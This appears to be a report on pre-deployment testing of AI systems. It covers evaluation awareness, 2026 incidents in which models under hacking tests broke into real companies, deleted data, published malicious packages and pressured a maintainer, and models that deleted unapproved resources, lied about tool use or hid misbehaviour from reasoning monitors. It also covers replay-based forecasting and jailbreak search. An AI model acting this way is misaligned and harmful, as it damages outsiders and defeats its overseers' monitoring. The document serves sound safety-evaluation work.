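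A safeguard needs testing together with the model it guards. Anthropic replayed three incidents from its own tests through safeguards that had not been running at the time. A classifier that checks each action before it happens would have denied 66 per cent of one model's actions, 55 per cent of another's and only 7 per cent of a third's. A separate monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the first model's actions. When the researchers removed that model's written reasoning, in which it argued that nothing around it was real, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

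Human reviewers are harder to reproduce in a test, because people who know they are being tested check more carefully. Suppose 1 in 200 refunds in the production approval queue is wrong. If half the refunds in the test are wrong, the staff will soon learn to look for errors and will catch a larger share of them than they would in production. Real reviewers also get used to false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks.

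### From simulated tools to a limited release

Testers have four main ways to try the assembled system:

| Option | Inputs | What happens to the outputs | Are customers exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Old or invented emails | A program imitates the order and payment services | No |
| Staging copy | Old or invented emails | The real software acts on test accounts | No |
| Shadow run | Live emails | The shop records them and does nothing else | Not to the outputs, but the new system handles their data |
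| Limited release | Live emails from a few customers | The shop sends the replies and pays the refunds | Yes |

Simulated tools are cheap, and a tester can make a simulated payment service time out on demand. But the simulation behaves the way its programmer thinks the real service does. A staging copy runs the real software, so it can reveal faults the programmer didn't know about.

A shadow run uses the current mix of customers instead of last year's. Over two weeks the shop receives 28,000 emails. If 0.5 per cent report a danger, as in the earlier set of 10,000, about 140 do. An assistant that recognises 84 per cent of them will miss about 22, but customers won't be affected because the existing system still answers them. A limited release to 5 per cent of customers over the same two weeks brings in about seven danger reports. The assistant will miss about one, and someone may get hurt.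 The release is therefore a poor way to look for rare, serious failures, and the shop should look for them before it begins.

A shadow run shows the tester only the first step of each conversation, because the customer's second email responds to the old system's reply rather than the new assistant's. Refunds are also a problem, since the software must either simulate the refund or stop when the assistant asks for one. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations to an unreleased model is similar to a shadow run.

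Only a limited release shows how people react to the assistant, including whether they believe its mistakes. Commey recommends logging the same checks in production as in testing and investigating any gap between the results. The shop should decide before the release which results will end it, and could start by having staff approve every refund.

### When the model recognises a test

Even a careful copy can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the runs that it treats as real, and it recognises 80 per cent of test runs as tests. The tester will measure

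0.8 × (failure rate in recognised tests) + 0.2 × 2%

If a model recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests, its measured failure rate can be well below or above its rate in real use. In this example, it fails 2 per cent of the time both in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise. If it behaves better in the tests it recognises and fails only 0.5 per cent of them, the measured rate is 0.8 per cent. If it is more careless in those tests because nothing seems to be at stake, and fails 6 per cent of them, the measured rate is 5.2 per cent.

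In September 2026 Anthropic reported on something close to the careless case, using simulated hacking exercises in which a model had to find hidden information that it could reach only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model treated something as fake in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted the computers as real but dismissed the people or programs it met as bots or actors.

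These figures give a lower bound on the rate of awareness. Mythos 5 must have voiced such a suspicion in at least 82 per cent of all its runs. The lower bounds for the two newer models are 31 and 33 per cent, and their true rates are higher because they sometimes concluded that the setting was fake and still behaved well.

A model's suspicion that it is in a test may not be what causes the harm, since a model trying to finish its task may produce the suspicion as an excuse. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explained that the company's models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs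 that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company. Researchers varied what it saw at that stage:

| Evidence added | Runs in which it acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
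| A banner forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Permission greatly affected this model's result, but realism had almost no effect, so a more realistic test would not have changed the result much.

Models also mistake real settings for tests. Researchers gave several models the transcripts of two incidents involving real systems and asked, at the point just before a harmful step, whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 answered correctly about 65 per cent of the time on one transcript and 79 per cent on the other, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were correct between 0 and 22 per cent of the time. Anthropic suspects that training in many simulated environments biases models towards this error. It also warns that models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make a dangerous model look safe, but these experiments don't measure that effect.

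Testers can at least measure how convincing their setting is. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how easily simulated audits can be told from real use. The shop could make a simple version by showing a judge 100 pairs of conversations, one test and one real in each pair. Guessing would identify the test about 50 times, so a judge who identifies it 90 times has found a giveaway, such as test orders that all have round prices. A judge who finds nothing may still have missed a clue that the model uses.

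### Tests that reached real systems

The opposite danger is a test that is too connected to the outside world. In 2026, several organisations disclosed such cases, all from tests of hacking ability in which the developers had switched off some or all of their usual safeguards.

OpenAI ran its agents on computers without direct internet access, but those computers could reach a shared server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. In July the agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got out through the server and broke into dozens of Hugging Face's machines. They obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

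An internal team at OpenAI had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The tasks also contributed, as 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

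Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment had left it open, so they had no barrier to get through. In seven runs, four models got into the systems of outside organisations. One downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines, and used what it collected to enter a security company's database. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it from stopping. It then read someone's personal information on a stranger's machine.

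Anthropic found three of these incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 runs. That search missed the fourth, which happened in January and was discovered in August, about seven months later. Before that discovery, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had complained that the earliest incident then known went unnoticed for about three months.

Other developers had used the same tester, Irregular. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta told reporters that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also names OpenAI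 among the developers whose models compromised outsiders in Irregular's tests. Rankiteo, a site that compiles security incidents and a weaker source than the others, reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after a configuration error in an Irregular exercise.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, in which the name of an invented company matched a real web domain. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that the company never gave the total number of incidents.

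The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in the 122 runs of seven models covered by its *Incident Report*. The developers' filters were off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (about 3 per cent). The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. No agent broke out of the isolated environment, and AISI found no resulting harm.

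### What the organisations changed

OpenAI is tightening the isolation of its test computers. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic now turns internet access off by default, and asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. A monitor must watch each run live. The same rules apply to outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. AISI will require a reason each time it grants internet access, and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. The company Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time.

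Most of these are ordinary precautions that the organisations already knew about. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but reviewed most only by sampling afterwards. Monitoring is also difficult here because, as Irregular points out, the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the tester asked for, and an ordinary alarm would flag nearly all of them.

### Realism against containment

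Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less capable than it is. This is a sound argument when the test measures what a criminal could do with the model once its safeguards are removed. A buyer learns little from that test about the product, which comes with its safeguards on. A developer needs results both with and without safeguards, and should contain the test without them more strictly, because the safeguards would otherwise limit the damage.

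Testers face a similar choice in wording the prompt. Anthropic now asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a connection is open by mistake, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim of no access would be false and would give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. But the note forbidding access stopped Opus 4.7 completely and, as with the coding agents, testers can't see what happens without the instruction if they always include it. They can safely leave it out only where the model can't reach any real systems.

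That is the case for simulated services. In the exercises that Anthropic built after its incidents, every website and server was an imitation, so a model could do its worst without hurting anyone. The results depended heavily on the scenario:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its isolated environment | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
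| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the middle column would think Mythos 5.1 behaved perfectly. The zeros in the last column would mean little by themselves, since the simulation might have been too simple to elicit bad behaviour from any model. But Anthropic also ran a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating, and that version attacked in 38 per cent of runs, so the simulation can detect at least one kind of dangerous model.

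Simulated services have two limits that more work may not remove. The first is that a model can correctly recognise the setting as fake, and Anthropic concedes that messages written by a language model can reveal this. Its automated tester also pushes models towards misbehaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The second limit is that a simulation contains only the routes its builders put there. The real incidents depended on a flawed server and a coincidence of names, which nobody would have known to include. To find such gaps, testers have to examine the real container. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the test environment, under close supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

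How much realism a tester gives up depends on what the agent needs. An agent that browses the open web uses millions of sites, and no imitation can cover them. The shop can closely copy the order system, document search and payment service that the support assistant uses. The main danger there is that test replies reach real customers. If the staging copy contains 1,000 past emails with their real addresses, one wrong mail server setting will send them 1,000 test replies, some promising refunds.

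## Forecasting failure rates by replaying real conversations

To predict how often an unreleased model will fail in ordinary use, a developer needs realistic test inputs. The most realistic ones available are usually the conversations people had with the model it will replace. OpenAI replays these conversations to the new model and counts the bad replies, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

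### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, running in software as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
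4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the model that grades each kind, and counts. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations and checks the forecast.

The method measures r(X→Y), the rate at which model X fails when it continues conversations that people had with model Y. It uses this rate to estimate r(X), the rate at which X fails in its own conversations after release. Failure rates on prompts chosen for their difficulty don't directly estimate r(X), because a model that fails on 5 per cent of those prompts may fail on one ordinary message in 10,000.

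### The test on four GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with a violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

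Forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the April forecasts, so knowledge of the outcomes could not have shaped them, but they were not made before release. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the forecasts preregistered and doesn't mention the revision.

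### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

A developer deciding whether to launch a model may only need to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The usual test covers nine of the 20 failures, which gives 27 comparisons across three model changes. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 92 per cent of cases, and the usual test did so in 54 per cent.

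| Comparisons | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The last row is recalculated from the published results. The older test's difficult prompts never drew an extremist reply from any model, so it wrongly predicted no change three times. Those errors show a real weakness in the older test, but they also account for much of the gap between the two methods. In the other ten cases, the methods disagreed only twice, both times about help with violent crime, and replay was right both times.

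A developer can't tell before launch which rates will change by 1.5 times, and so can't tell which forecasts belong to the more reliable group. The better guide to a forecast's reliability is therefore 20 out of 27.

### How close the forecast rates came

To measure the size of an error, the team divided the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. The median error was 1.5, so a typical forecast for a failure that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or about 7. Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts did much better or worse than that:

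| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was about 21 times too low, so over a million replies the developer would have expected 17 cases and seen 352. Calculator hacking is fairly harmless, but an error of that size in a dangerous category could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

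A harder baseline for replay to beat is the assumption that failure rates will not change. Williams and colleagues scored both methods with the loss formula from the refund classifier, which gives a larger penalty when a forecast assigned a lower probability to the actual number of failures. Replay had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The registered analysis had put replay slightly ahead on average because a typing error gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The difference in averages was not statistically significant with either figure.

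Across the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, any method that separates common failures from rare ones will score well on this measure. The published GPT-5.4 figures give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The old rates also have a median error of about 1.5.

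Replay predicted the new rates better than the old rates did for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Some of this advantage comes from selecting failures that changed, because a forecast of no change does badly on them. But a forecast of no change can never warn of an increase. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the replay forecast was within 5 per cent of the new rate. Replay looks more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring each rate.

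Replay also estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did for six of the nine failures those prompts cover. The prompts were a weak baseline, because the team converted their scores into rates by fitting a separate line for each failure to data from only three earlier models. The team also corrected an error in this baseline after seeing the outcomes, and says the result of the comparison (p = 0.047) shouldn't count as confirmation.

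### An unfaithful environment or different conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the replay software differs from the live product, or because people say different things to the new model. The team separated these errors with an extra replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own real conversations. The conversations in that replay are the right ones, so any difference from GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the software. The total error is then a product:

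r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ] × [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ]

The first bracket is the error from the environment, and the second is the error from the change in conversations. Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the extra replay gives 20 and the real rate is 16. The environment multiplied the rate by 1.25 and the old conversations halved it, so the errors partly cancelled and the forecast was 0.625 times the real rate.

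For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the live product's software, and say they have since fixed it.

Replays of the support assistant's conversations could also be misleading because order records change after the original email. If the shop replays a January complaint in March, the order search may show that the customer has since received a refund. The assistant would then correctly refuse a refund, and the replay would miss a mistake that the assistant would have made in January. To avoid this, the shop would have to restore each order to its state on the day of the email.

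The choice of conversations also affects the forecast. For a typical failure, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions during that time may explain some of this. The team sampled conversations from long periods and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

A developer can measure the replay environment's error before a launch by replaying the current model on its own conversations. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 times for forbidden content and 1.5 times for dishonesty and similar failures. Several errors in the second group were too large to be noise. OpenAI therefore compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. It predicted about the same amount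 of forbidden content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. The significance test would flag about one in ten types of failure whose rate had not changed, and OpenAI did not correct for testing many types at once.

According to the same document, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the software too much. Without that check, a forecast is much like any other test score. A developer who improves the software between releases could keep the old version and run it again after the launch to check its forecasts.

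### Looking for failures nobody has listed

Grading requires a list of failures to look for, but a new model may fail in a way that isn't on the list. Calculator hacking was a new kind of failure when it appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated audit on a replay of that model, so the method would have revealed the failure before release. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of dishonest or similar behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations it studied.

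This is one success on a fairly common failure that the team already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of failure at rates above about 3 in 100,000. That conclusion assumes the audit detects every new kind of failure that appears at least ten times in the sample, which nobody has shown.

### Whether the model notices the replay

Real conversations should give a model few signs that it is being tested. To check this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the records from each group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file named "solution.py" often revealed that a record came from a traditional test.

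The team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about how someone might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, at a similar rate in the replay, and in 62 to 76 per cent of tests designed to provoke scheming or cheating.

In this test, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, in a style the new model might not recognise as its own. Evidence from agents is less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra before its release, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 0.76 per cent in the original records. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because several models had produced the original records. GPT-5.6 Sol showed such awareness in only 2.8 per cent of the same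 replays.

Tools may be part of the reason. According to a reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models tend to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. Such errors and changes also happen in real use, so removing them all would make a replay less realistic.

### Replaying agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the very damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model invent the tools' responses instead, and gave it four aids:

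- the record of the original task, so that an identical request could get an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past requests to tools and their responses
- access to network services that let it read but change nothing

The team tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw the real and simulated versions of each task's last turn and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time without the aids and 49.5 per cent with all four aids, which is close to chance. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. In later launches, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulation 42 per cent of the time for Sol and 42.6 per cent for Astra.

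OpenAI has used the method to compare new coding agents with old ones. The replay predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Monitoring of real use by staff showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted material on three others without asking.

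The replay for Astra covered 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for actions of this severity and 73 of Sol's, a difference that chance would very rarely produce. However, Astra searched for passwords and keys more often. The monitor also relies heavily on a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because OpenAI's other tests of Astra, including some that judged only its actions, also found less misbehaviour.

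### Replay with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the main study because its conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older versions of ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

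In the main study, failure rates forecast from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the real rate, although the original conversations were with models that didn't have this fault.

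Some forecasts were much less accurate than the average suggests. Over a slightly different set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found that one in 20 forecasts missed the real rate by more than a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six failures most closely connected with agents as for the rest. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consist only of a greeting, so the sample contains little that resembles an agent's work.

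An outside auditor usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average forecast error for dishonesty and similar failures from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to see the reasoning that preceded the answer.

Public data also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, and the two agreed almost perfectly. They warn that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. A second grader produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

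### Who grades the forecast

OpenAI made the forecasts, built the graders and ran the checks after release. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The company has published unflattering results, including the failure to beat the old rates, which makes its account more credible. But outsiders can't inspect the conversations behind it.

Using the same grader before and after release can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because the grader's mistakes affect both measured rates. Suppose a failure's true rate is 8 per 100,000 and the replay produces only 2, so the forecast is off by a factor of four. If the grader also flags 10 harmless replies per 100,000 in both sets, the measured rates are 18 and 12, and the forecast appears to be off by a factor of only 1.5. The team used graders that OpenAI had validated earlier, but OpenAI says that its grader for fabricated facts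 is less precise than the others. To correct for these mistakes, people would have to check samples of both the replies the grader flagged and those it passed.

### What the replay leaves out

The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, excluding business accounts, companies that build on the model through its API, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The support assistant, which reads customers' photos and issues refunds, resembles much of the excluded traffic, so the shop would need to replay its own emails.

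Rare failures are harder to find when there are fewer conversations to replay. In a fortnight's 28,000 emails, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies would appear about 28 times, but one that occurs 5 times in 100,000 would appear only once or twice. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Developers can look for rarer harms by deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for that selection, although Williams and colleagues leave this to future work.

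In the chat study, the new model also wrote only one reply per conversation, so the replay can't show what happens after a user acts on slightly bad advice. Early trials with several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, possibly because most of the 20 failures can occur in a single reply. OpenAI tests conversations about mental health separately, with simulated users, because some problems may emerge only over a long exchange. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI wrote that a test should match the length of real tasks.

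Past conversations can't include requests that people will make only because the new model can handle them. For example, if an assistant gains the ability to cancel subscriptions, last month's customers won't have asked it to.

Attackers are the extreme case because they choose messages for their effect on a particular model. Suppose 50 of every 100,000 old conversations contain a jailbreak that worked on the old model. The developer trains the new model to refuse it, and the replay correctly shows 50 refusals, so the forecast failure rate is zero. A week after release, someone finds and publishes another wording. If the same 50 people switch to it and it always works, the real failure rate is 50 per 100,000.

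More old conversations wouldn't correct that forecast, because attackers need the new model to practise on before they can write the messages that succeed. The US institute's hijacking tests showed how much such practice can help. Replay can still show how the new model handles old attacks that people keep sending, but to find new attacks, the developer has to search as an attacker would. Before and during the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, alongside its replay, to search for jailbreaks that work across many requests.

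## Turning test results into an estimate of exposure

Replaying old conversations gives a developer failure rates for ordinary use. A shop deciding whether to launch an assistant also needs to know how many customers the assistant will harm in a month and how much a thief could take. This is the shop's exposure, the expected number of harmful failures over a stated period, given the expected traffic and attackers. The best estimates come from tests, but some methods score the threats on paper instead.

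### Scores without tests

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, describe a scoring method for attacks on machine-learning systems that an engineer can use without knowing the research on such attacks. It has five components:

1. Someone who knows the system answers a questionnaire about its design, how easily one chosen kind of attacker could reach it, and how much each kind of failure would hurt. ChatGPT first rewords the questions to suit the system.
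2. A fixed table, drawn up with experts, links each attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it causes.
3. A database supplies the success rates of similar attacks in published research.
4. The software calculates a score for each attack.
5. It ranks the attacks, and a language model describes how the top five might happen in this system.

The score begins with feasibility. The software multiplies the answers for all the conditions an attack needs, each between 0 and 1, takes the logarithm and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Likelihood is this feasibility times the published success rate. The software works out likelihood separately for digital and physical attacks and combines the two. Impact grows with the number and severity of the harms:

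impact = 1 − (1 − harm₁)(1 − harm₂)…

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

(The published impact formula omits the leading "1 −", without which worse harms would lower the score.) Take an email that tries to talk the support assistant into an undeserved refund. If its feasibility is 0.9, similar attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and the harms score 0.8 for lost money and 0.5 for lost trust, then

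- likelihood = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- impact = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9
- score = 10 × 0.36 × 0.9 = 3.24

The 40 per cent success rate comes from other people's systems. If the shop's own testers had succeeded 2 per cent of the time, the same formula would give 0.16. When no published attack matches closely, FRAME uses looser matches and gives them less weight. More than half of the publications in its database concern computer vision. A language model extracted the records, and a manual check of 50 of them found an average accuracy of 0.8.

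The formula rescales feasibility so that the most feasible attack on the list gets a 1 and the least feasible a 0, however well the owner has protected the system. The scores can therefore rank the threats to one system, but a score of 6 for one system and 3 for another doesn't show that the first is in more danger.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six applications in use: a model that scores product reviews, a malware filter for email, controllers for a mobile network and a satellite, and models that judge image quality and product relevance. For the review model, the attacker could post reviews as a buyer. The attack with the highest score, 5.98, was rewording a review repeatedly while watching where it appeared on the page. Attacks that slow the model down or copy it scored below 3. The owners agreed that manipulated rankings were their main worry.

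Three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy across the six applications. But the experts and owners judged rankings they had already seen, and agreeing with a sensible list is easier than producing the same one independently. The evaluation did not compare the scores with attacks on these systems, and none of the six is a chatbot or an agent.

FRAME can rescore a threat after the owner adds a defence by multiplying the old score by the attack's new success rate. The old score already includes the old success rate, so this method counts the success rate twice. In the researchers' example, a score of 6.0 falls to 1.8 when retraining cuts the success rate to 30 per cent. If the rate had been 80 per cent before retraining, the score should fall only to 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.25.

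Severity ratings do a narrower job. They tell engineers how urgently to fix a flaw that somebody has already found. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early guide of this kind for Microsoft, organised around the 2019 failure taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) announced a newer scheme, which includes these ratings:

| Flaw | Circumstances | Severity |
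|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf, with no click needed | Critical |
| Prompt injection | Does the same, but the user has to click | Important |
| Prompt injection | Only changes what the model writes | Content issue, assessed separately |
| Poisoning | The model's output affects other users | Critical |
| Poisoning | The model's output affects only the attacker | Low |
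| Model stealing | The model is confidential | Critical |
| Membership inference | The training data are confidential | Moderate |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not in scope |

An email that gets the support assistant to send out another customer's order works without anyone clicking, so it would be critical. An undeserved refund on the attacker's own order doesn't clearly fit any row of the table, because no other user loses anything, and there is no row for accidents. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table contains no success rates. Like Manadhata and Wing's metric, FRAME and the severity table can help the shop decide what to fix first, but not estimate how many failures to expect.

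### No failures in 3,000 trials

For accidents, the shop can draw *n* emails at random from its traffic and count the failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. A cautious tester asks how high *p* could be before a clean result became a 1-in-20 fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

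After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. The shop receives about 60,000 emails in a normal month, but suppose it expects 100,000 a month in the run-up to Christmas. At that volume, the clean test is compatible with up to about 100 failures a month.

The bound holds only if the trials resemble the traffic, which in December includes people returning gifts without an order number. The trials also have to be independent, so five emails from the same dispute count for less than five trials. If the grader detects only 80 per cent of failures, the bound rises to 125 a month.

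The estimate also depends on the definition of a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, as the shop does here, and repeats the calculation under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, and the broadest adds gibberish and failures to refuse. A shop that changes its definition between two releases can't compare their estimates.

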